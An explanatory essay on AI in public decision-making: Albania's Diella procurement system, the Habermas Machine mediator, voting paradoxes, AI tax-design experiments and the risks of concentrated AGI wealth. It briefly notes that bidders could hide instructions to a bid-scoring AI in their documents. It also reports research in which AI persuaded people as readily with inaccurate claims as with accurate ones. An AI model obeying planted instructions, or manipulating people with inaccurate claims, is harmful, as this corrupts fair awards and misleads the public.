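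Whether the AI scores bids fairly also depends on how its developers build it. Unlike a fixed formula, a model that learns from past tenders may come to favour certain bidders. Brojka warns that if past winners won their contracts through hidden corruption, the model will keep favouring them and help to legitimise the outcome. A bidder might also hide instructions to the AI in its documents, a tactic to which language models are known to be vulnerable.

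More capable AI could help with the other stages too. A system with access to company registers, market prices and past tenders could detect that three bidders share an owner, or that one entrepreneur had appealed against a dozen awards and then withdrawn every appeal. But the documents would not show why he withdrew them. Somebody would have to persuade him to talk despite his fear, and he might hesitate to go to the police when one of their senior officers is a suspect.

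### Alice, a tool for auditors

Brazil has given AI a more limited role in procurement. Its Office of the Comptroller General, which audits the federal government, developed a system called Alice to detect fraud and manage risk in real time. Alice flags suspect tenders, and human auditors decide what to do about them. Brojka cites Alice as an example but gives no figures for how much fraud it has caught, so the comparison with Diella is about design rather than results.

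It matters whether a system flags tenders or decides them. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and a tool flags 80 percent of the rigged ones and 10 percent of the honest ones. It produces 135 alerts, 40 correct and 95 false. This helps auditors greatly, because they can find 40 rigged tenders by checking 135 instead of 1,000. But if the tool could cancel tenders by itself, it would cancel 95 honest ones. In both cases, the ten rigged tenders it missed would go ahead, perhaps with less scrutiny than before because they had passed the test.

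A fair test of such a tool would count how many of its alerts turn out to be correct and check a random sample of unflagged tenders for fraud it missed. Counting the tenders that auditors stop after an alert would not be enough, because some of them may contain honest mistakes rather than fraud.

Alice also belongs to an institution that checks other people's purchases. Brojka mentions a Spanish early-warning system for corrupt tenders that citizens and academics developed, and Ukraine's ProZorro, which she credits to civil society. Such tools give outsiders more power to question an award. She infers that Albania's amendments serve mainly to make officials' work easier, not to increase public scrutiny.

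### Who holds the power

Rama announced that he was handing procurement over to an AI system, but so far he has handed over very little. Diella has no staff or budget of its own, and AKSHI, which answers to Rama, built and runs it. The decree makes Rama responsible for how Diella functions, which answers the opposition's question politically. But the government has never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, so a company that lost a contract because of a faulty score would not know whom to hold responsible. Legal tests for delegating decisions will matter more once there is a working system.

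If Diella or Gjoni starts scoring bids, the officials who now mark them will lose much of their discretion. That power will pass to the people who write the criteria, choose the training data, maintain the software and decide when to overrule it. A corrupt businessman who used to bribe a different committee for each tender might then need to bribe only one administrator at AKSHI. Jorida Tabaku, a Democratic Party member of parliament, fears that the system will be a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuses.

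Centralisation could also make honest oversight easier, because auditors could examine one set of records instead of notes from hundreds of committees. In November 2026 Rama promised that anyone with concerns could check the process manually (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). He expects losing bidders to go through every page at first, and hopes they will eventually accept that the winners deserved to win. That would give the awards some of the legitimacy they now lack, if bidders can also see the criteria and the reasons for each score, and can appeal to a body outside the prime minister's control.

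Such independence has let SPAK's prosecutors search villas, trace bank accounts and charge the heads of an agency that reports to the prime minister. Andi Hoxhaj, a law expert at King's College London, told Jakes that the government had not interfered in the investigation. But Zweers and colleagues warn that SPAK's independence is not yet secure, and Rama has resisted lifting Balluku's parliamentary immunity. Better AI could give SPAK many more leads, but Albania's politicians can still affect how far its prosecutors can follow them.

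## AI mediators in political disagreement

Before an AI system can score bids for a contract, people have to agree on what makes a good bid. In politics, that kind of agreement is often missing. Some researchers therefore want AI to mediate by helping people who disagree find a position they can share. This is a clear case of handing the decision back to people, since the AI supplies only the wording.

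The founding experiment, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

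### How the Habermas Machine works

Participants, usually in groups of five, discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never speak to one another. Each of them deals only with the machine, much as a human mediator might meet each side of a dispute in private. One question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion, usually with reasons.
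2. A language model drafts many possible group statements based on the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the group votes again.

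The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 439 people in 75 groups and making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and received a bonus each time their group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. No professional mediators took part. The machine's statements were about 20 percent longer, which affected the ratings, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Tessler and colleagues attach more importance to speed, since the machine took seconds and people took several minutes.

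Participants chose the statement revised after the critiques over the first one about two-thirds of the time. The critiques also gave minorities more influence. People on the less popular side made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statement and 36 percent in the revised one.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the share of members on the larger side minus the share on the smaller. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one out of five discussions. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups grew from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not rise among 372 other people who only read and rated one another's opinions,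 so exposure to different views was not enough. But groups converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the method of mediation may matter more than the AI.

Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed nine questions in an online citizens' assembly. Randomly selected residents in such assemblies usually hear from experts before making recommendations, but this one had no experts. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The machine cannot check facts, so its statements may be badly informed if the participants are.

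### What later research has found

Later studies have mostly tested related uses of AI instead of repeating the experiment. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 people discussed in small groups which of several candidates was best, each starting with only part of the information. When a language model facilitated a whole group's discussion, at least two members learned all of the best candidate's outstanding qualities in half of the groups. This was a better result than with no AI or with AI help for each person separately. The AI helped people fill gaps in their knowledge on a task that had a correct answer, unlike the question of how many asylum seekers to admit.

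A more radical idea is to let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes such agents and points out that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Their attention therefore limits the whole process.

Flechtner (2026) gives a reason to be careful with AI representatives in *The Deliberative Deficit*. He reviewed 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. His main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, compares how similar two people's reasons are with how similar their policy preferences are. Two opponents can score highly if their reasons account for their disagreement, while two allies score badly if they support the same policy for unrelated reasons. The AI groups argued as respectfully and with as much justification as people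 do, but their scores on the index improved only slightly, and least on ethically contested questions. They also started with about a third of the diversity of human groups, and their views moved further apart as they talked, whereas people's views usually converge.

The Habermas Machine avoids part of this problem because its opinions come from people. But Tessler and colleagues mainly measured endorsement and agreement. Many participants said they had learned about other viewpoints, which is weaker evidence of shared understanding than an index like Flechtner's would provide.

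AI mediation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A mediator could then find common ground among people who trust AI and present it as the view of the whole community.

Governments and other organisations have used more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies to inform decisions, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* Digital platforms are at an earlier stage. Stanford researchers piloted one called DELiberationIO with the city of Washington, D.C., and hoped to do more work on "actual relevant policy issues", according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*. Micah Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie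 Endowment for International Peace, thinks that AI could extend good dialogue from dozens of people to tens of thousands, but that democratic institutions cannot yet govern it properly.

Other critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the scholar Volpe that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to reach consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that operators could instead ask the same system to describe where people disagree. A council that has to choose between two groups of residents might find that more useful.

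Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. Its training data, goal and voting rule all reflect somebody's view of what deliberation is for, and participants may not notice these choices. In a letter to Science, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may trust the machine because they think it is objective. If so, some of its advantage over human mediators could come from a misunderstanding of how it works, though we cannot tell how much from the original experiments.

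### Why an endorsed statement is not yet a decision

Suppose a town has £10 million to spend and its residents disagree about whether to build a nursery, run a bus service or open a care home. A mediator proposes the statement "The town should support people at every stage of life", and 90 percent of residents endorse it. Parents take it to mean the nursery, while pensioners take it to mean the care home. The money is still unspent, the council has no duty to act, and the residents disagree as much as before.

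Optimizing a system for the highest endorsement rewards vague statements, because every specific commitment gives somebody a reason to object. In a January 2026 follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that with large groups their method might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than those of the human mediators, but only in groups of up to five. Showing residents several budgets and asking which ones the statement rules out could reveal vagueness. If supporters of the nursery and supporters of the care home each think the statement permits the budget they prefer, they have agreed on very little.

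Someone with authority must also adopt the result, pay for it and answer to the people it disappoints. The follow-up essay opens with a US example. In the early 2000s, critics complained that the rules for allocating donated kidneys might discriminate against older patients. Public consultations led to a new formula that weighs ten variables, but the process took 20 years. An AI mediator might have read and summarised the comments much faster. But kidneys are scarce, so any formula puts some patients ahead of others, and a body with power over the waiting list still had to choose which formula to use.

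### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

The council could instead ask residents to vote on the three projects. In an example with three voters, A is the nursery, B is the bus service and C is the care home.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

A majority prefers A to B (Ann and Cara), B to C (Ann and Ben) and C to A (Ben and Cara). So whichever project the council picks, two of the three voters would prefer the same other project.

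Each voter has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. The cycle also gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the chair puts A against B first and then the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A win, and starting with C against A makes B win.

The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785, as *Beyond Arrow* (2026) recounts. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule does not get rid of the difficulty. Suppose a rule turns individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. People might reasonably expect five things of it:

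- It works for any rankings that the voters may have.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's choice between A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, whatever they think of C.
- No single voter always gets their way.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule can meet all five conditions. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) show that a rule that meets every condition except consistency can produce a voting cycle that runs through every available option.

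Better information does not solve the problem of voting cycles. Suppose an AI adviser tells Ann, Ben and Cara exactly what each project will cost and whom it will help. Ann may still care most about children and Cara about the elderly. New facts could change someone's ranking and break the cycle, but they could also create one. If Cara had first ranked the projects A, C, B, the nursery (A) would have beaten both alternatives. If she then learned that the town's only care home was about to close and moved C to the top, her new ranking would create a cycle.

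Even without a cycle, the choice of voting rule can determine the winner. Suppose 100 residents vote on the same projects:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

If the project with the most first choices wins, the town builds the nursery, with 40 votes. If the last-placed project drops out and its supporters' votes go to their second choice, the care home wins by 60 to 40. If the winner must beat each alternative in a direct vote, the town gets the bus service, which beats the nursery by 60 to 40 and the care home by 65 to 35. All three results come from the same honest rankings. An AI system could work them out instantly, but each rule rests on a different idea of fairness, and residents who know the rankings will probably favour the rule that suits them.

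The Habermas Machine also needs such a rule. The follow-up essay gives the example of the Schulze method, which would select the bus service here and produce a three-way tie among Ann, Ben and Cara's projects. Designers could also choose a rule that gives minorities more weight. They could try to avoid Arrow's theorem by measuring how strongly people feel, but they would then have to assume that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and participants would gain by exaggerating.

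Replacing the vote with a single score does not help either. In a cycle, A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that this also limits AI training, because a reward model gives each possible answer a score and so cannot represent cyclic preferences.

To scale up mediation, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages. This makes the process easier to check, but who sits at which table can affect the result. If nine people at three tables took majority votes, two tables might favour a nursery by two to one while the third opposed it by three to none. Most tables would then support the nursery, although five of the nine people opposed it.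 Searching for common ground reduces this risk because it takes account of the losing side, but does not remove it.

AI can still help in some of these situations. Majority cycles cannot arise if everyone sees the options as points on one line, such as a low, medium or high budget for buses, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. A good mediator might help people see a dispute this way. It might also find a fourth project that everyone prefers, such as an affordable building for both children and pensioners. But when no such project exists, residents have to decide who gets less. Votes on redistribution are especially prone to cycles, because the losers can usually win over part of the majority by offering it a larger share.

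### Political superintelligence

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, hopes AI can improve politics far beyond mediation. In a 2026 essay for Free Systems, he calls the tools for this "political superintelligence" and divides the work of building them into three layers.

The information layer would make voters and governments better informed. Hall cites research on American newspapers which found that where papers covered politicians more intensively, voters knew more about them and voted in a less partisan way, and legislators worked harder. But AI models can also mislead voters. In Japan, his team found that models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models had access to a lot of material on the party's website and very little from established newspapers.

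In the representation layer, every citizen would have an AI delegate that follows council meetings, comments on proposed rules and suggests how to vote. Hall's own experiments show how such delegates could fail. Agents that did repetitive work began to express different political values. Others gave sensible advice on shareholder votes, but small changes in the wording of a proposal could reverse their advice. And because a company controls the model behind the delegate, a citizen might not be able to rely on the delegate when filing a complaint against that company.

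Hall calls the governance layer, the rules that limit AI companies, the hardest. Some companies have published "constitutions" for their models, but each company writes, interprets and enforces its own and can rewrite it at any time. Hall wants binding limits with outside enforcement, but admits that companies have little incentive to accept them. AI agents have not shown that they can design good rules for themselves. When Hall asked a group of them to do so, their constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and they got almost nothing done.

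Hall, who discloses that he advises Meta and others, regards most of these failures as design problems that researchers can solve. He makes an exception for conflicts of values and positions, which he says "no amount of intelligence can undo". If Ann, Ben and Cara each had a perfectly faithful delegate, the delegates would report the same three rankings and reproduce the cycle.

### AI as a social technology

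In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi cite Hall's hopes as an example of utopian thinking about AI. They treat AI as a social technology, a systematic way of organising relations among people. Markets and bureaucracies are older examples. All three handle the complexity of society by simplifying it, as a price or a census category does. Every simplification discards information, and some people gain from what it leaves out.

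Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades, which let buyers trade without inspecting every load. But grain elevator owners could mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated and struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical.

A group statement simplifies in the same way. It replaces several people's opinions with one paragraph, and the choice of what to keep affects whose concerns reach the council. Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to be good at finding common themes in thousands of public comments but poor at spotting the rare comment that contains something new. If 2,000 residents write about the bus service and one of them mentions that the planned route floods every winter, a summary might report strong support for buses and omit the flooding.

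More capable AI would probably miss fewer such comments, so this part of their argument may weaken with time. Their point about power is less likely to weaken, because any summary short enough for a council to read must leave something out, and the people whose concerns are omitted may not know it. Hall also worries about power, which is why he includes a governance layer. He differs from Farrell and Shalizi mainly in expecting good design to solve most of the problems, whereas they expect each design to help some groups at the expense of others. The Habermas Machine supports their view, because its designers can give minorities more influence by changing the voting rule, but no experiment can establish how much influence minorities should have.

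### Agreement found and agreement produced

A mediator may find a position that people already share, or it may persuade them to adopt one. Research suggests that AI could be very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, an AI system or a human tried to change participants' views on British policy in a text conversation. The table shows how far each group of humans moved participants on a 100-point agreement scale, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

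| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Many returned after about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, and still lost to it by about 4 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

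AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

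Most of the effect faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The participants were also paid to have long conversations with strangers, which many voters would not bother to do.

These results do not show that the Habermas Machine persuaded anyone improperly. Its statements averaged about 126 words, it was not instructed to win people over to one side, and participants reported no change of view in 60 percent of the discussions. But Tessler and colleagues interpret the shifts on prisons and asylum as genuine deliberation, partly because groups that saw more statements leaning one way did not clearly move that way. That test would miss a statement that sounds balanced but whose facts were selected to favour one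 side. The comparison with people who only read one another's opinions is also inconclusive, because either good mediation or skilful persuasion could explain why the machine's statements had more effect.

A council could check an AI mediator's work by giving the same opinions to mediators from different companies and seeing whether residents reach the same position. It could also trace each claim in the mediator's statement back to something a participant wrote, and ask an independent expert to check the facts. Six months later, it could survey the participants again. If most had returned to their old views, the agreement would be a weak basis for a policy that has to last for years. Even if the agreement lasted, it could still have come from persuasion.

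Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies behind the most persuasive systems could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They could do this even if every campaign had equal access to the systems. This problem is harder with an AI mediator, because people expect a campaigner to take sides but may be less guarded with a system that claims to speak for everyone.

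## Taxes and the sharing of AGI's gains

People who endorse the same statement about fairness can still disagree about the tax rates it implies. In 2022, two research teams had AI systems design rules for sharing money instead of starting from such a statement. One system set taxes for simulated workers, and the other designed a rule that human players then voted on. Both did well against standard alternatives, but the researchers first had to choose how to measure success.

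### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions score well. Simulated workers learned to earn money, and a simulated government, called the planner, learned to tax them.

The workers move around a small grid, collect wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Each worker wants after-tax income but dislikes effort, and values each extra coin a little less than the one before. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of each year, it shares the tax revenue equally among the workers.

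Training both levels together is unstable. When the planner changes a tax rate, the workers adjust their behaviour, so the planner has to learn which taxes work while that behaviour is still shifting. The researchers therefore trained the workers first without taxes, then under largely random taxes, before the planner began to optimise.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and elasticity, a measure of how strongly people's income responds to taxes. In a simple economy where each worker decides only once how much to work, the formula is known to be optimal, and the planner found nearly the same rates. In the house-building economy, they report that the planner beat the formula on both goals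 they tried.

| Goal given to the planner | Gain over Saez's formula, 4 workers | Gain over Saez's formula, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' well-being, with more weight on low earners | Over 8% | 2% |
| Equality times total income | Over 12% | 8.6% |

The formula did worse than the planner because it assumes one person's response to a tax does not affect anybody else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led that builder to buy less wood and stone, so the poorer workers who sold these materials earned less. The planner did better even though high earners learned to move income between years so that more of it fell into low-tax brackets.

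No real taxpayers took part, however, and the workers could not hide income, move abroad or vote the planner out. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of such research, notes that the planner taxed extra income at more than 50 percent at every level, and at up to 80 percent for people on lower incomes. Few governments would consider such rates. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to the real world.

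### Three tax schedules and three winners

Somebody must choose what the planner maximises before it can start learning. This choice also affects how the older tax systems compare. Saez's formula always scored higher than the US tax on weighted well-being, but the US tax often scored higher on equality multiplied by total income, especially with ten workers.

To see why, suppose a country of three people can choose among three tax schedules. Taxes affect how much people work, so each schedule leads to a different total income and a different division of it.

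| | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 10, 20, 90 | 20, 30, 50 | 22, 22, 22 |
| Total income | **120** | 100 | 66 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Equality (1 − 1.5 × Gini) | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Equality times total income | 40 | **70** | 66 |
| Income of the poorest person | 10 | 20 | **22** |

The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has all of it. For three people, it is the sum of the differences between each pair of incomes, divided by three times the total income. In schedule B the differences of 10, 20 and 30 add up to 60, and dividing by 300 gives 0.2. With three people the coefficient cannot exceed two-thirds, so Zheng and colleagues multiply it by 1.5 in their definition of equality to make equality run from 0 to 1.

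A ranks first by total income, B by equality times total income, and C by the income of the poorest. All three calculations are correct and use the same forecasts of how people will behave.

Multiplying equality by income builds in a precise judgement about how much inequality matters. For three people, the result always equals total income minus the gap between the richest and the poorest, so each coin of gap cancels one coin of income. In schedule B, the result is 100 minus 30. Schedule A would win if each coin of gap cancelled only 0.3 coins of income, and schedule C would win if it cancelled 1.2. A better simulation could predict the incomes more accurately, but it could not show which of these numbers is right.

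The measure also leaves out effort. If the person who earns 50 under schedule B works 70 hours a week and the person who earns 20 works 20 hours, some people would find the gap fair. Others would first ask whether the second person could find more work.

AI can still help by finding better options. A tax schedule that produced incomes of 23, 40 and 80 would beat A, B and C on all three measures. The third person would still prefer the 90 coins under A, but supporters of three different ideas of fairness could agree on it. Whether such a schedule exists depends on how people respond to taxes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the AI Economist's results depend on the chosen measure of welfare and on the simulation including all the ways people respond.

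### A rule that wins votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tried to avoid choosing a formula for fairness. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they trained an AI system to design whatever rule for sharing money would win the most votes.

Their experiment used a game for four players. In each of ten rounds, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides it among the players. Under an equal split, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4, while the group gets 1.6, which makes the game a collective action problem. In most versions, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received fewer, in some cases only 2.

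The researchers recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. The AI system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. In the main test, 2,508 new participants played under the AI's rule and under one of three older rules, then voted on which one to use in a final game for money.

| Older rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the AI's rule instead |
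|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins each player put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that each player put in | 54.5% |

The AI's rule was closest to the liberal egalitarian one, which treats a player who gives 2 coins out of 2 the same as one who gives 10 out of 10. But the AI's rule paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. It won 63.3 percent of votes against rules applied by 61 trained human referees, who earned £2 per vote. It had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule when inequality was greatest.

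Koster and colleagues also trained a version on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. It mostly paid the three poorer players, which looks like an obvious way to win a majority. But when real people played, the richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off, including the poorer players. Tax designers therefore need to know how people actually react, and AI could be very useful for finding out.

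Letting people vote replaces one human choice with two others, the voting rule and who gets to vote. The researchers let votes determine the winner and gave each player one vote. Under the most unequal division, the richest player received 10 of the 16 coins handed out each round but had only one of the four votes. If votes had depended on coins, as they depend on shares in a company, that player would have had 62.5 percent of them. Only people in Britain and the United States who had signed up for paid online tasks could take part in the vote.

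Among the three schedules above, B beats both A and C if each person has one vote, so there is no voting cycle. The two poorer people prefer B to A, and the two richer people prefer B to C. But if the richest person held most of the votes, A would win.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority can use such a system against a minority, and suggest adding protections like those in law. They present the method as a way to design policies that elected representatives would adopt or reject, and say it does not support "AI government".

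### What followed the two experiments

Some later work has tried to make AI-designed rules easier to understand. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) tested a rule for sharing a resource that runs out if people take too much and give too little back. The AI's rule gave generously when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to players who did not contribute. The researchers studied the rule and wrote a simpler version that people could understand. The simpler version performed about as well, and players preferred it.

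Other researchers have replaced the simulated workers with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates up to 100 workers whose incomes and backgrounds match US census data. A language model proposes taxes, and in one version the workers can vote to replace it at the end of each year. The abstract reports higher welfare than under Saez's formula, but the introduction reports only similar welfare. *TaxAgent* (2025) also reports beating the formula in simulation.

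Such workers are more varied than the builders on the grid, but the researchers supply some of their opinions. In one example, the instructions describe an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success, so we learn little about real entrepreneurs when the simulated one objects to a tax. People also still choose the goal. Karten and colleagues, for example, give more weight to workers with lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues consider the whole field largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

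### When wages no longer spread the income

In both experiments, people earn their income by working or contributing, but AGI could break that link. Today most adults live on wages, their own or a household member's, so the labour market determines much of how income is distributed without a vote. Kalash argues in *The Abundance Paradox* that if AI did most of the work, distribution would become "a political choice rather than a market outcome". Governments might pay everyone an income from taxes on AI profits. AI companies might instead pay their users, in which case belonging to a platform could matter more than citizenship.

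A richer society could therefore find it harder than a poorer one to decide how to distribute its wealth, because fewer people would have a claim to it through their work.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores how badly this could go. He calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an outcome that may be unlikely but would be disastrous, and he describes three ways in which it could develop:

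- Ownership becomes concentrated. To stay ahead of China, the US government exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. With cheap capital and government backing, these companies buy up other industries, and they raise their prices once customers cannot manage without them.
- The rich stop depending on everyone else. Governments and owners have needed healthy, educated people as workers and soldiers. If machines fill both roles, the powerful have less reason to pay for schools or a basic income.
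- People lose their skills. Workers who cannot compete with AI put less effort into learning, which makes them even easier to replace.

The first of these depends on AI remaining expensive or hard to copy, and the other two do not.

Carvalho also expects public finances to come under pressure just as more people need help. Suppose a country raises 30 from taxes on wages and 10 from taxes on profits, and then wages halve and the lost wages become profits. The government can tax those profits if local companies earn them, but if they go to an AI company abroad, tax revenue falls from 40 to 25. The company can also reduce its taxable profit by charging its local branch high fees for its technology. A government in this position would have to bargain with the companies that supply its economy, and Carvalho thinks they would gain a say in its spending.

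### The intelligence curse

The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series, develops the second part of Carvalho's scenario. It is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments. A ruler who can live off oil revenue does not need taxes from a prosperous population, and so has less reason to educate people or listen to them. The essays argue that AI could have the same effect on every country, because states and companies would no longer need human workers. Citizens would then lose the bargaining power that helped them win rights and public services.

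This argument explains why a promise to share the gains might not last. It is an example of the inability to commit in the list of obstacles. A government might sincerely introduce a generous basic income, but a later one could cut it, and people without work could not strike or withhold their taxes in response.

Some evidence counts against this bleak view. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government put much of the money into a public fund. Most pensioners in rich countries do not work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Carvalho himself points out that ending Social Security, the public pension, would be dangerous for American politicians. So votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, but pensioners live among workers who support them and expect to retire one day. It is less clear how well votes would protect people if almost nobody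 worked. The wider loss of human influence over institutions is a further risk.

According to the essays, redistribution alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because it depends on the goodwill of whoever controls the wealth. The Intelligence Curse recommends technology that makes people more productive rather than replacing them, and that spreads control of AI widely. It also recommends that governments fund defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, so that fear of misuse does not become a reason to concentrate AI in a few hands.

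Part of this plan is to prolong the period in which people working with AI outperform AI alone. The essays predict that this period will last at least a few years. They estimate that, on the trend when they were written, AI would need almost seven years to handle month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability. They say algorithmic breakthroughs would very likely shorten this, but predict that AI will take longer to master vaguer work that depends on context.

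### Why growth and markets might be enough

Optimists can accept that ownership will be unequal and still expect nearly everyone to gain. If AGI multiplied every income in the three-person example by ten, the poorest person under schedule A would have 100 coins, more than the richest person had under any of the original schedules. The three measures would still rank different schedules first, but the choice would matter far less.

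Competition could spread the gains without redistribution. Suppose drawing up a contract costs 100 today and an AI system can do it for 10. If many companies offer such systems, the price falls to about 10 and customers keep nearly all of the saving. If one company controls the technology, it can charge 99 and keep nearly all of the saving itself. Carvalho accepts that the risks he describes would shrink, though not disappear, if AGI were cheap to build and run. He thought this had become much more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download.

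Wages might also survive if computing power stays scarce, because companies would use it where it earns the most and keep paying people to do other work. If some people still earned nothing, a much larger economy could support them with a small tax. If output grew from 100 to 1,000, a 5 percent tax would raise 50, half of today's total output. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) examines how capable AI would have to be to pay for a basic income even if it replaced human workers and no new jobs appeared.

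This is a good argument that there could be enough for everyone, but a weaker prediction that everyone will get some of it. Lower prices only help people who have money to spend. If every price fell by 90 percent, a person with a tenth of her former income would live as well as before, but a person with no income still couldn't buy anything. Land in a popular city might not get cheaper at all, because AI cannot make more of it. Carvalho cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who found that new technology raised ordinary living standards only under certain conditions, such as workers having bargaining power.

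The optimistic case therefore requires governments to keep AI companies competing and to be able to tax them, and markets do not guarantee either.

### Who would have to act, and when

Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, doubts that a basic income would be enough, because it guarantees a minimum but does not prevent a few owners of AI from becoming more powerful than governments. In The Manila Times (2026) he proposes a "universal basic share", which despite its name is a limit on how much of the world's wealth one person or small group can hold. He adds that many affluent people should support it, since even today's millionaires could end up powerless. In a later article for Mint, he calls for a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income.

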